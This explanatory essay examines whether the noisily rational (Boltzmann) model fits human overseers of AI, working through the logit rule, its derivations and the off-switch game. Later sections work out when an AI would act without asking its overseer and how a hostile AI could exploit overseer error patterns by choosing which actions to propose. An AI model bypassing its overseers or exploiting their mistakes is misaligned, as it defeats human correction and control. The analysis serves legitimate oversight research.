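# Is the Noisily Rational Human a Defensible Model of an AI Overseer?

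## What is a noisily rational overseer?

Many AI systems work under a human overseer, a person who judges what the system produces or proposes to do and can approve, correct or stop it. For example, a programmer's AI agent is tidying up an old project and proposes a command. The programmer sees the text of the command and can approve or refuse it. Nearly all such commands are harmless, but this one, if approved, would delete rows from a database that customers are using. Refusing it would delay the work by a minute while the agent looks for another way.

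To estimate how likely an overseer is to give the wrong answer, researchers need a model of how people choose. Since the late 2000s, the usual model in AI has been the *noisily rational* human, also called Boltzmann-rational after a formula from statistical physics. This person picks better options more often than worse ones, and errs less often as the difference between the options grows. The model is reassuring about oversight because it implies that the mistakes that would matter most almost never happen.

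### The logit rule

The model starts from *value*, a number for how good each option is for the person choosing. The *value gap*, written d, is the value of the best option minus the value of the alternative, so it is also what an error costs. A second number, the *rationality parameter* β, measures how strongly choices follow value. A noisily rational person chooses each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of β times its value. This is the *logit rule*, and Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it out in full as

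P(option) = exp(β × value of the option) / sum of exp(β × value) over all the options.

With only two options, everything except the gap cancels, and the chance of error is

1 / (1 + exp(βd)).

| Value gap d | Chance of error, β = 1 | Chance of error, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 27% | 48% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 43% |
| 10 | 0.0045% (1 in 22,000) | 27% |

When the gap is zero, the two options are equally good and the overseer is equally likely to choose either. At β = 1, each additional unit of value in the gap multiplies the odds of choosing correctly by about 2.7, which is why the middle column falls so fast.

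At β = 0 a person chooses at random, and as β goes to infinity they always take the best option. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) counts this range among the model's attractions. Some papers invert β. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which models a robot that a person can shut down, divides value by β where the formula above multiplies, so its β = 0 is the perfectly rational human. Economists also divide, using a scale they call σ. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that economists and machine learning researchers arrived at the same choice probabilities independently.

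### Why β means nothing without a unit

β and d enter the formula only as a product. Suppose someone has watched an overseer for a year and knows exactly how often they err on each kind of decision. That record settles βd for each kind of decision, but it leaves β itself open. Double every value and halve β, and the predicted choices are the same to the last decimal. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes this as a basic obstacle to estimating how rational people are, because any pair of rewards and noise level that fits the behaviour has infinitely many rescaled twins that fit it just as well.

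A harm scale from the software industry illustrates the difficulty. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's post about its coding agent, grades the harm in agents' sessions from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file is a 0, deleting rows from a production database is a 7, and leaking a company's entire source code is a 10. These grades weren't designed as units of value, but if we treat them that way, the chance that our programmer approves the deletion is about 1 in 1,100 with β = 1 and one in three with β = 0.1. The scale gives us no reason to prefer either value of β.

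There are two ways to identify the noise level. One is to fix the unit of reward by convention. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) requires the weights on the different components of reward to add up to one, and sufficiently varied comparisons then determine the noise level as well. The other is to calibrate with known rewards. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) gave people a set of values to act on in a simple grid navigation game, so the experimenters already knew every gap and β was the only unknown.

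Much work does neither. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the plain version of the model amounts to setting β to 1, so the estimated values absorb the scale. A person who chooses erratically then looks the same as one who doesn't care much about anything.

For many purposes that is harmless, but it becomes a problem when someone wants an error rate for a grave decision. They have to estimate β where errors are common enough to count, hold the unit fixed, and then assume that the same β applies when the gap is many times larger. This assumption is about people, so algebra can't justify it, but it is common. Lindner (2023) observes in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* that models of human feedback usually combine fixed preferences with a constant level of noise.

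### Three jobs for one formula

AI researchers put the logit rule to work in three ways, and it helps to keep them apart.

One is to read a person's values from their choices. This is *inverse reinforcement learning*: ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for good behaviour, while the inverse starts from behaviour and searches for the reward behind it. Several groups of researchers, with different motives, settled on the logit rule for this task in 2007 and 2008. Among them were Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who collected twelve weeks of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, more than 100,000 miles of driving. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles on interstates and the number of hard left turns, and supposed that a driver takes a route with probability proportional to the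 exponential of its weighted score. Better plans are, in their phrase, "exponentially more preferred". They then looked for the weights that made the drivers' actual routes most probable. (No β appears in their formula, because the weights carry the scale.)

On trips held out for testing, the model's most likely route matched 79% of the distance the driver covered. A model that assumes drivers take the fastest route matched 72%. Rawat and Rust describe a later, much larger version for Google Maps, fitted to 110 million trips, that improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

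The rule is also used to train AI systems on comparisons, the basis of *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). A person picks one output from each pair, and a program learns a reward that would explain the picks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed what they called a "human overseer" pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The judging was done by contractors, who took three to five seconds per answer. The researchers modeled the probability of preferring one clip as a function of the difference in total reward, using the two-option logit rule. In this setting the rule is called the *Bradley-Terry model*, after two statisticians who published it in 1952. Elo chess ratings work in much the same way, converting a difference in points into a chance of winning. According to *Deep Reinforcement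 Learning* (2026), the Bradley-Terry model is still the most common basis for training reward models.

For our programmer, the model's most important use is predicting whether an overseer will step in, and whether they will be right to. Jeon and colleagues treat switching a robot off as a choice between "off" and "do nothing", so a robot whose owner shuts it down in a panic should conclude that it was about to do something terrible. *MILE* (2025) models a person who watches a robot and may take over the controls. The person's own action follows the Boltzmann formula, and they are more likely to take over the more that action improves on what they expect the robot to do. The off-switch game mentioned above is another example, as is *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), whose robot assumes either a Boltzmann-rational human or one who acts at random with a fixed probability,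 whatever is at stake.

Those last two humans look similar on everyday decisions but very different on grave ones. Christiano and colleagues encountered this difference at the start. They modified the logit rule by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because human raters, they wrote, have a constant probability of error that does not decay to zero as the difference in reward becomes extreme. Half of those random answers will be right by luck, so the adjustment creates an *error floor* of 5%, a minimum chance of error however large the value gap is. At a gap of 10 and β = 1, the pure logit rule gives one error in 22,000 answers, while the adjusted rule gives one in 20, about 1,100 times as many.

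That discrepancy matters little for training on comparisons, because the program mostly needs to learn which outputs are better, and a few percent of random answers on easy pairs seldom change the ranking. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) justifies the Bradley-Terry model on the grounds that it gives a simple quantity to minimise, and acknowledges that it doesn't capture every source of variation in what people prefer. But the discrepancy is central to deciding how far to trust a human veto over a catastrophic action, and a formula that works well for training can work badly for that decision.

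A model can also predict people's behaviour well without recovering their values well. Ghosal and colleagues simulated extremely short-sighted people, who gave almost no weight to anything beyond the next step. A noisily rational model could reproduce their behaviour almost perfectly, but it recovered their values less accurately than a model that accounted for the short-sightedness, because many different sets of values explained the behaviour about equally well. Poor prediction is a more serious problem. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that if the rule cannot explain what people do when their reward is known, nobody can use it to infer the correct reward from behaviour alone.

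### Noise, systematic error and missing information

The logit rule has room for one kind of mistake, which is noise. Suppose the programmer has read the command, understands that it will delete customers' data, and hits the wrong key. Run the same decision a hundred times and such slips scatter around the right answer, so a majority vote would remove them. (A slipping finger, it has to be said, has no obvious reason to slip less when the database is more valuable. Even pure noise need not have the shape that the rule gives it.)

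A *systematic error*, or bias, is an error in a predictable direction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a rater who rewards a confident answer even when it is wrong. Asking that rater again does not help, and asking ten more people with the same weakness makes the wrong verdict look well supported, which is worse. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies a tool for noise to bias, adjusting β so that less trustworthy comparisons count for less in training. This limits the damage, but a low β by itself can only describe a rater who is closer to guessing, not one who reliably prefers the worse answer.

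With *missing information*, the overseer may choose sensibly given what they believe and still be wrong. Suppose the agent labels its command "remove temporary records" and the programmer believes the label. Refusing is actually better by 7 units, but the programmer thinks approving is better by 1 because it saves a little time. With β = 1 they approve 73% of the time, and this rises towards 100% as β increases, so a more rational overseer makes the mistake more often. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) includes this possibility in its model, where the person sees only an observation, forms a belief about what the AI did, and judges the events they believe took place. The simpler models leave it out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human knows what the robot's action is worth, and list uncertainty about the robot's plans among the complications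 for future work.

An error rate alone can sometimes rule out noise as the full explanation. A noisily rational person choosing between two options will, on average, pick the one that looks better to them at least half the time. In an experiment that Anthropic reports, 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command during a coding session, and only 143 refused it. If the testers had preferred to refuse, no non-negative value of β would predict 86% approval. Either approving looked better to most of them, since they were working in a test environment with no codebase of their own at risk, or many of them were not evaluating the command at all.

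Usually the signs are less clear, and choices alone will not reveal which kind of error the chooser is making. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that any values, combined with any levels of attention, can exactly reproduce any record of how often people preferred one option to another, given the right *defaults*, meaning leanings towards an option regardless of its value. More data of the same kind does not help, but evidence from outside the choices does, above all experiments in which somebody other than the chooser knows which option is better and by how much.

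Evidence of that kind makes it possible to answer two questions about the noisily rational overseer. The first is whether people's mistakes become exponentially rarer as the value gap widens, with no minimum error rate and no systematic bias. The second is whether this pattern holds for rare, irreversible and grave decisions, where the overseer has had little practice and nobody can wait for errors to learn how often they occur.

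## Why is this rule used, and what do its justifications assume?

Researchers have derived the logit rule from at least four very different starting points. Each derivation holds something about the chooser fixed, and what it holds fixed determines whether β stays the same when the stakes rise.

### Luce's choice axiom

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce based a theory of choice on a condition now called *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA), under which the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on which other options are available. If our programmer picks plan A three times as often as plan B, the ratio should still be three to one after the agent adds plan C to the list.

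Luce proved that if people satisfy this condition, we can give each option a positive number so that the probability of choosing it is its number divided by the total for all the options on offer. A person's choices determine these numbers except for a common multiplier, as Yellott (1977) explains in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*.

The argument so far doesn't involve value. If we defined an option's value as the logarithm of the number assigned to it, the logit rule would hold by definition. But we couldn't use it to predict mistakes, because a mistake is a choice that is worse by some outside standard, such as whether the customers still have their data.

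To get a prediction, we must also assume that the odds depend only on the value gap. Suppose A is one unit better than B, B is one unit better than C, and a gap of one unit gives odds of three to one. Someone who picks A three times as often as B, and B three times as often as C, picks A nine times as often as C. So a gap of two units gives odds of nine to one, and a gap of three gives 27 to one. The exponential is the only increasing function that turns sums of gaps into products of odds.

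*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) uses this argument as the first step of a longer proof. The proof separates chance, where the outcome is outside the agent's control, from choice, where the agent selects it. It applies expected-utility theory to chance. For choice, Pitis requires IIA and *monotonicity*, meaning that better options get higher probabilities and that improving an option never makes the whole menu worse. Together these conditions yield the logit rule and a formula for the value of having a choice.

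This argument assumes that β is constant, since the same function of the gap has to cover every pair of options, trivial or grave. Pitis notes that no set of axioms determines the size of β. Pitis also offers the theorem as advice on how an artificial agent should choose, whereas Luce was trying to describe people, so the theorem gives us no evidence about overseers.

The argument also needs at least three options. Pitis points out that with only two, any increasing function of the value gap satisfies IIA. The programmer who can approve or refuse has two options, so an overseer with a 5% error floor satisfies IIA just as a noisily rational one does. With a third option, the overseer with the error floor would violate IIA, because a fixed share of random answers distorts the ratios between choice probabilities.

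People who have data only on pairs can instead test what Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, call Luce's product rule, which requires the odds to multiply from pair to pair, as they did for A, B and C. But someone who approves or refuses one command at a time never chooses between two commands, so we have no chain of odds to check.

Pitis advises against the rule when some of the options resemble each other. The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in 1960. The usual example now is a traveller who is indifferent between a train and a red bus and takes each half the time. If an equally good blue bus is added, the logit rule gives each vehicle a probability of one third, although the new bus gives the traveller no reason to take the train less often. Pitis's own example has eleven equally good responses from a language model, ten of which are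 paraphrases of each other. The rule gives the ten paraphrases a combined probability of 91%.

For an overseer the effect could be serious. Suppose refusing is better by 7 units and β = 1. If the agent proposes its deletion once, the rule gives an error rate of about 1 in 1,100. If the agent lists ten wordings of the same deletion beside a single "refuse", the rate rises to 1 in 110. The usual remedy is a *nested logit* model, which puts similar options into a group and models the choice between groups before the choice within them. (Experimenters have found people violating IIA in other ways too, which grouping doesn't necessarily fix.)

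### Value plus noise

In 1927, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that each option has a true value, but a person perceives it with random noise and picks whichever option looks best at that moment. The programmer might judge the same deletion slightly less harmful at five o'clock than at nine.

Thurstone tentatively assumed that the noise follows the normal distribution, or bell curve. Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley later showed that the *Gumbel* (or double exponential) distribution, which has a longer tail on the right, reproduces Luce's rule exactly. Yellott proved that no other distribution of independent noise does so when people choose among three options as well as two, though others do when people choose only between two.

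Yellott also found an intuitive condition that only the Gumbel distribution satisfies. If someone choosing between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk is instead offered ten identical servings of each, they still get only one drink, so it seems reasonable that their chance of choosing coffee shouldn't change. When every serving has independent noise, only Gumbel noise guarantees this. With Gumbel noise, the highest noisy value among ten servings has the same spread as the noisy value of a single serving, shifted upwards by the same amount for every drink.

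In this derivation, the noise on each option has a standard deviation of about 1.28/β, so β = 1 means that the programmer's impression of an option's value is typically off by a little over one unit. If β is constant, the noise is as large for a scratch file as for a production database. That is a peculiar assumption about judgment, since a person who estimates repair costs to within 30% can be off by $30 on a $100 job and by $30,000 on a $100,000 job. If the noise grows in proportion to the payoffs, β shrinks in the same proportion, and raising the stakes does not change the error rate.

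The shape of the noise also matters, but only for the decisions we care about most. The table compares three candidates: the Gumbel noise behind the logit rule, Thurstone's normal noise, and exponential noise, which matches Dawkins's 1969 model of choice for choices between two options. The difference between two options has the same spread in every column.

| Value gap d | Gumbel noise (logit rule, β = 1) | Normal noise | Exponential noise |
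|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 29% | 23% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 57 million | 1 in 4,900 |

The columns are practically the same at a gap of 3, but they differ by a factor of more than 10,000 at a gap of 10. According to Yellott, all three models fitted a large set of Dawkins's pairwise choice data very well. So a researcher can confirm the logit rule on everyday decisions and still have almost no idea how often people make the worst mistakes. In research on memory, the main rival to the logit rule is signal detection theory. *Revisiting the connection between the Luce's choice rule and signal detection theory* observes that researchers seem to choose between the two more by the tradition of their field than by evidence.

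The noise also has to treat both options alike, which rules out systematic errors such as those that a misleading label causes.

### An acceptable shortfall

Jeon and colleagues justify the rule using information theory. They start with a person who *satisfices*, Herbert Simon's term for settling for an option that is good enough. On average, this person's choices fall short of the best available by some amount ε.

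Many patterns of choice have an average shortfall of ε. Jeon and colleagues select the one with the greatest *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread, because any other pattern would assume something we don't know about the person. In the selected pattern, the probability of each choice is proportional to exp(β × value), with β set so that the average shortfall equals ε. A person with a larger ε has a smaller β.

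But β also depends on the options. With two of them, a mistake costs d, so the average shortfall is the chance of error times d. Setting that equal to ε gives

chance of error = ε / d.

This falls far more slowly than an exponential. A programmer who errs 27% of the time when the gap is 1 has an ε of about 0.27. If ε stays fixed, they err 2.7% of the time when the gap is 10, or once in 37 decisions. With β fixed at 1, they would err once in 22,000. At a gap of 100, a fixed ε still gives one error in 370 decisions, while the logit rule with fixed β gives an error rate of practically zero.

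We can still write the fixed-shortfall overseer in logit form, but then β has to equal ln(d/ε − 1)/d, which shrinks towards zero as the gap becomes large. In our example, β is 1 at a gap of 1, 0.36 at a gap of 10 and 0.06 at a gap of 100. The entropy argument can't prevent this, because with two options the shortfall alone determines the chance of error, so maximising entropy adds no further constraint.

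An overseer like this loses the same amount on average from every decision, whatever the stakes. Real people may well insist on a smaller average loss when the stakes are higher. But to keep β at 1, the programmer would have to cut ε from 0.27 to 0.00045 as the gap goes from 1 to 10, and the derivation gives no reason to do so.

### Attention at a price

Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, remark that the Gumbel distribution has no clear economic or psychological justification, and derive the logit rule from the cost of attention instead. Their decision maker doesn't know what the options are worth but has beliefs about it, and before choosing can ask about anything in as much detail as they like. Each unit of information costs λ, and the amount of information is the expected reduction in their uncertainty, again measured by entropy. This can be pictured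 as a fee for each yes-or-no question.

The best strategy leads to choices that follow a modified logit rule:

P(option) = P⁰(option) × exp(value / λ) / sum of P⁰ × exp(value / λ) over all the options.

Here 1/λ takes the place of β, so a person who finds information hard to get looks less rational. The new term, P⁰, is the probability, before the person has looked at the case at hand, that they will choose the option, averaged over all the cases they expect to come across. The formula reduces to the plain logit rule only if all the options look alike beforehand, so that every P⁰ is the same.

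"Approve" and "refuse" do not look alike to an overseer who has seen hundreds of harmless commands. Suppose that refusing is better by 7 units when a command is dangerous, that approving is better by 1 when it is harmless, and that λ = 1. Under Matějka and McKay's conditions, the overseer then wrongly approves 5.7% of dangerous commands if one command in 100 is dangerous, and 58% if one in 1,000 is. If dangerous commands are rarer than about one in 1,700, the overseer does best to stop reading and approve everything. Under the plain logit rule, the overseer would wrongly approve only 0.09% of dangerous commands in all three cases. The higher error rates occur even though the overseer is using their attention as well as anyone could, given the effort it takes them to get information.

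Of the four derivations, this one gives the best reason for β to stay constant when the stakes rise. If every payoff doubles and the price of information doesn't change, the overseer gathers more information, exactly as if the price had halved. In the example, the overseer then stops reading only when fewer than one command in 1.4 million is dangerous, instead of one in 1,700.

That depends on people being able to take in more information when the stakes rise. Christopher Sims, the economist who introduced rational inattention, also studied people whose capacity to process information is fixed. Multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change how they should use that capacity, so their error rate stays the same and their effective β falls to a tenth of its earlier value. A programmer with forty approvals to clear before lunch is probably closer to this fixed-capacity case. Learning how much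 people can increase their attention requires experiments on incentives, because the mathematics can't settle it.

The overseer also has to know that more is at stake. They decide how hard to look based on what they expect, so a catastrophe they never thought possible doesn't make them look any harder.

Under rational inattention, a traveller who knows that the red and blue buses are equally fast treats them as one option and takes the train as often as before. A new option may also make an old one more popular, which cannot happen in any version of value plus independent noise. In Matějka and McKay's example, a person always takes a safe option because it isn't worth finding out whether a riskier one is better. When a third option with a very large possible gain or loss is added, investigating becomes worthwhile, and the person then sometimes picks the risky option that they used to ignore.

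### The case for using it anyway

Defenders of the rule mostly don't claim that people satisfy all of this. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it one of the simplest variations on the assumption that people are completely rational, and point to its use in explaining how people bet and how they look at adverts. The rule has only one parameter, and researchers can add to it without rebuilding it. To model people who plan in familiar chunks, such as "take a taxi", instead of weighing every possible route, Cundy and Filan kept the logit rule and added the chunks to the list of options. This made them much better at predicting the goals of people playing Wikispeedia, a game of finding a path between two Wikipedia articles.

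The rule also lets researchers model many kinds of human feedback in the same way. For each kind, Jeon and colleagues ask what else the person could have done, and which robot behaviour each alternative stands for. A demonstration is a choice among all the paths the person could have shown, and a shove on the robot's arm is a choice among all possible shoves. Spoken instructions, praise and the state someone left a room in fit the same pattern. If the pieces of evidence are independent once the reward is known, a robot can combine them by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate β for each kind. This would be hard if each kind of feedback had its own psychological theory. However, Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with the wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand.

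Pitis adds that perceptual noise, information costs and axioms all lead to the same formula, and takes this as evidence of the formula's importance. This is a fair point about how probability spreads over the options within one decision, but it doesn't carry over to decisions with different stakes, where the derivations disagree. Suppose an overseer with β = 1 faces a value gap of 1, and so errs 27% of the time. Then suppose every payoff becomes ten times as large while the decision stays just as difficult.

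| What stays fixed | β afterwards | Chance of error afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the noise, in units of value | 1 | 0.0045% |
| Price of information, if the options look alike beforehand | 1 | 0.0045% |
| Average shortfall ε | 0.36 | 2.7% |
| Size of the noise, as a share of the payoffs | 0.1 | 27% |
| Total capacity for information | 0.1 | 27% |

### What an overseer would have to be like

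Grave mistakes are as rare as the logit rule with constant β predicts only if the overseer belongs in one of the top two rows. The first row requires an overseer who judges catastrophes as precisely, in absolute terms, as trivial matters. It also requires their rare large misjudgments to follow the tail of one particular distribution, which we can't confirm from their everyday errors.

The second row is more plausible, since people can slow down and read more carefully. But it assumes that the overseer has time to spare, and that each extra minute is as easy to spare as the last. The overseer must also expect that a serious case may turn up, and start each decision with no leaning towards approval. That last condition is the hardest to meet when an AI system is usually safe, because an overseer who learns from experience will learn to approve.

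## What does the rule predict when an overseer can veto an AI's action?

Suppose the programmer meets those conditions, so that β stays the same however much is at stake. Then we can work out how much harm the programmer's mistakes will do, and whether an AI that shares the programmer's goals should ask permission before acting. The standard model for this is the *off-switch game*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed to find out when an AI has a reason to leave its off switch alone.

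### The off-switch game

An AI with almost any goal has some reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal afterwards. To counter this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed giving the AI the goal of doing what is best for the human, while leaving it uncertain about what that is.

In the game, the AI is considering one action, whose value to the human is U. This may be positive or negative. The human knows U, while the AI has only a probability for each value it might take. The AI moves first and has three options:

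- act at once, bypassing the human, which yields U
- switch itself off, which yields 0
- propose the action and wait, after which the human either allows it (U) or switches the AI off (0).

Both players receive the same payoff, and asking costs nothing.

Our programmer's agent is in roughly this position, with "refuse" in place of the off switch. Suppose the agent believes there is a 90% chance that its command is a harmless cleanup worth 1 unit, and a 10% chance that it will delete customers' data, a loss of 7 units.

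| The agent's move | If harmless (90%) | If it deletes data (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 1 | −7 | 0.2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask a perfectly rational overseer | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Ask a noisily rational overseer, β = 1 | 0.73 | −0.006 | 0.66 |
| Ask someone who flips a coin | 0.5 | −3.5 | 0.1 |

Asking the perfectly rational overseer is worth 0.7 more than the next best move. With such an overseer, this advantage is never negative, and it is positive whenever the AI thinks the action could turn out either way (Theorem 1 of the paper). The overseer allows good actions and stops bad ones, so an AI that wants what the human wants is better off when it is stopped. Even an AI that is 99% sure of its judgment gains from asking, though only a little.

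The argument depends on both the AI's uncertainty about U and the human's competence. An AI that already knows U can't learn anything by asking, so it has a reason to bypass anyone who might make a mistake. And if the human's answer has nothing to do with U, as with the coin, asking is never better than acting on the AI's own best guess.

### A noisy overseer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then consider a noisily rational human, who "occasionally makes the wrong decision in 'unimportant' situations". They call this "only a very simple kind of suboptimality".

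In the deletion example with β = 1, the programmer refuses 27% of harmless commands but approves only 1 in 1,100 destructive ones. These mistakes lower the value of asking from 0.9 to 0.66, and more than 99% of that loss comes from refusing harmless commands.

Theorem 2 gives the advantage of asking a noisy human when the AI's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

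advantage = σ² × (average slope of the approval curve) − |μ| × (chance that the human overrules the AI's best guess).

The approval curve is the probability that the human allows the action, plotted against U. If the curve rises steeply, the AI learns a lot from the human's answer. The second term is what the AI would lose if its off switch were triggered at random, for instance by lightning.

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, turned this into a simple test. In the notation used here, the AI does at least as well by asking as by any other move if and only if

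|μ| ≤ βσ² / 2.

To see why, compare an action worth x with one that does x of harm, for any amount x. A noisily rational human is exp(βx) times as likely to stop the harmful action as the good one. An AI with these beliefs considers the good action exp(2μx/σ²) times as likely as the harmful one. For asking to be worthwhile, the first ratio must be at least as large as the second. The x in both exponents cancels, which leaves the test above.

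With β = 1 and σ = 1, the AI asks the human when μ, the benefit it expects from acting, is between −0.5 and 0.5. If μ is higher, it acts without asking. If μ is lower, it switches itself off without asking, because the human might wrongly tell it to go ahead.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the case against asking the overseer with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is almost certain about what it should do and the toddler has very little idea, so showing the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

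The example is convincing, but the logit rule makes odd predictions about it. With a β of 0.01, the toddler errs 48% of the time when the gap is 10, which is close to a coin flip. If the car is heading for a crash and the gap is 1,000, the rule predicts that the same toddler will err only once in 22,000 decisions. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a toddler would struggle to understand what was wrong with the car's driving, and a worse crash wouldn't make this any easier to understand. If β is constant, the rule predicts that anyone with a β above zero will almost always decide correctly once enough is at stake.

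They also warn designers against making an AI more uncertain than the evidence warrants. In their simulations, extra uncertainty makes the AI more willing to wait, but past a certain point it makes the AI less useful, and more steeply so when the AI has more actions to choose from.

### A cap on the harm that mistakes can do

For a noisily rational overseer with two options, the expected loss from a decision (the value gap times the chance of error) is

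d / (1 + exp(βd)).

When the gap is tiny, errors are common but cheap. When it is large, they are expensive, but their probability falls much faster than their cost rises. The worst case is in between, at a gap of about 1.28/β, where the overseer errs 22% of the time and loses 0.28/β on average. (Setting the derivative to zero gives exp(βd) × (βd − 1) = 1, which has the solution βd ≈ 1.28.)

So the model caps the expected harm from human error. With β = 1, an overseer who makes 10,000 decisions can expect to lose at most about 2,800 units in total, even if each decision concerns the survival of a city.

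The next table compares this overseer with two others. One is noisily rational but answers at random 2% of the time, so their error rate never falls below 1%. The other errs 5% of the time whatever the stakes.

| Value gap d | Expected loss: logit rule, β = 1 | With a 1% error floor | Constant 5% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| 100 | practically 0 | 1 | 5 |

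In the first row, the constant-error overseer does best of the three, and telling the other two apart would take a very large number of decisions. In the last row, the logit overseer loses practically nothing, while the other two lose more than they did when less was at stake. With a lower error floor, the loss still grows, but it becomes large only at bigger gaps. If the floor is one in a million, the expected loss is small at a gap of 100, reaches one unit at a gap of a million, and keeps rising beyond that.

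These models also imply different strategies for a hostile AI. Against the pure logit overseer, it would do the most damage by endlessly making proposals with a gap of about 1.28, because the overseer would almost certainly refuse anything much worse. If the overseer has an error floor, the AI should instead repeatedly propose the most destructive action it can think of. A company that relied on the first model would assign its extra reviewers to medium-sized decisions, which would be a poor way to guard against a catastrophe.

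### The error floor in practice

The 5% floor in Christiano and colleagues' reward model is the best-known exception to the pure rule in this literature. They justify it in one sentence, cite no measurements, and list it among several changes they found helpful in early experiments. They then tested some of their design choices by removing them one at a time, but not the floor. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that they don't explain how they chose the 10% chance of a random answer, which produces the floor, and estimates the figure from data instead.

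A floor makes sense in training whatever the true error rate is. The program adjusts its reward estimates to make the human's answers as probable as possible, and its penalty for each answer is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave that answer. Under the pure logit rule with β = 1, the penalty for a slip is about 10 when the gap between the options is 10, and about 100 when the gap is 100. The program would have to distort its estimates badly to fit one slip. With a 5% floor, the penalty never exceeds 3.

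*B-Pref* (2021), a set of tests for algorithms that learn from comparisons, similarly includes some simulated teachers that follow the logit rule but give the opposite answer with a fixed probability.

This is evidence about what engineers find useful, and only weak evidence about people. It also shows that researchers who had to fit real human answers did not take the extreme end of the logit curve literally. Most versions of the off-switch game set no minimum error rate for the human.

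### An overseer with a constant error rate

We can rework the game for an overseer who gives the wrong answer with a fixed probability e. Let B be the AI's expected benefit from the action, counting harmful outcomes as zero, and let H be its expected harm, counting good outcomes as zero. In the deletion example, B is 0.9 and H is 0.7.

Acting alone is worth B − H. An overseer with error rate e blocks a share e of the benefit and lets through a share e of the harm, so asking is worth (1 − e)B − eH. An AI that expects its action to be good on balance therefore gains by asking only if

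H / B > e / (1 − e).

With e = 5%, the right-hand side is 1/19, or about 0.053. The deletion has a ratio of 0.78, well above that, so the agent should ask.

Suppose an AI's beliefs about the action's benefit follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the expected benefit is 1, then B is 1.083 and H is 0.083, so the ratio is 0.077 and the AI asks. If the expected benefit is 1.5, the ratio drops to 0.019 and the AI acts alone, even though it believes there is a 6.7% chance that the action is harmful. The AI switches from asking to acting alone at an expected benefit of about 1.14.

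Multiplying every payoff by 1,000 makes both B and H 1,000 times as large, so their ratio and the AI's decision stay the same. An AI with an average of 1,500 and a standard deviation of 1,000 still goes ahead without asking. It estimates that the overseer would save about 28 units by stopping harmful actions and lose about 76 by stopping good ones.

The logit overseer, by contrast, makes fewer mistakes as the payoffs grow. If β = 1, the overseer of the AI that expected a benefit of 1 gives the wrong answer about 26% of the time before the payoffs grow. Afterwards, they err about once in 3,000 decisions, and only when the action makes almost no difference. The table shows the largest average benefit at which the AI still asks, measured in standard deviations of its beliefs.

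| Payoffs multiplied by | Logit overseer, β = 1 | Logit overseer with a 1% error floor | Constant 5% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

An AI that asks at 500 standard deviations is practically certain that its action is good. It asks anyway because, according to the model, the overseer is even less likely to be wrong. An error floor of 1% lowers the figure from 500 to 1.7.

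This affects how we should read the original result. People often take the off-switch game to show that an uncertain AI will defer to a reasonably sensible human. For small and medium stakes, that depends on the numbers. For very large stakes, an AI that assumes a logit overseer will almost always defer, but this is because the formula assumes that people hardly ever make grave mistakes. An AI that learned from experience that its overseers make such mistakes 5% of the time would conclude that it should sometimes bypass them, and it would conclude this just as readily when lives depended on the answer. (Whether real error rates fall as the stakes rise is a question for experiments.)

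The constant-error overseer also appears in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025), which replaces the logit curve with a human who acts rationally with a fixed probability. This makes the game easy to solve. *Corrigibility* is an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off.

### Later versions of the game

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, objected that it is often unnatural to assume bell-curve beliefs and logit errors. They set out to allow any beliefs and any pattern of errors, and concluded that the AI needs only five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the human's chance of being right in each case.

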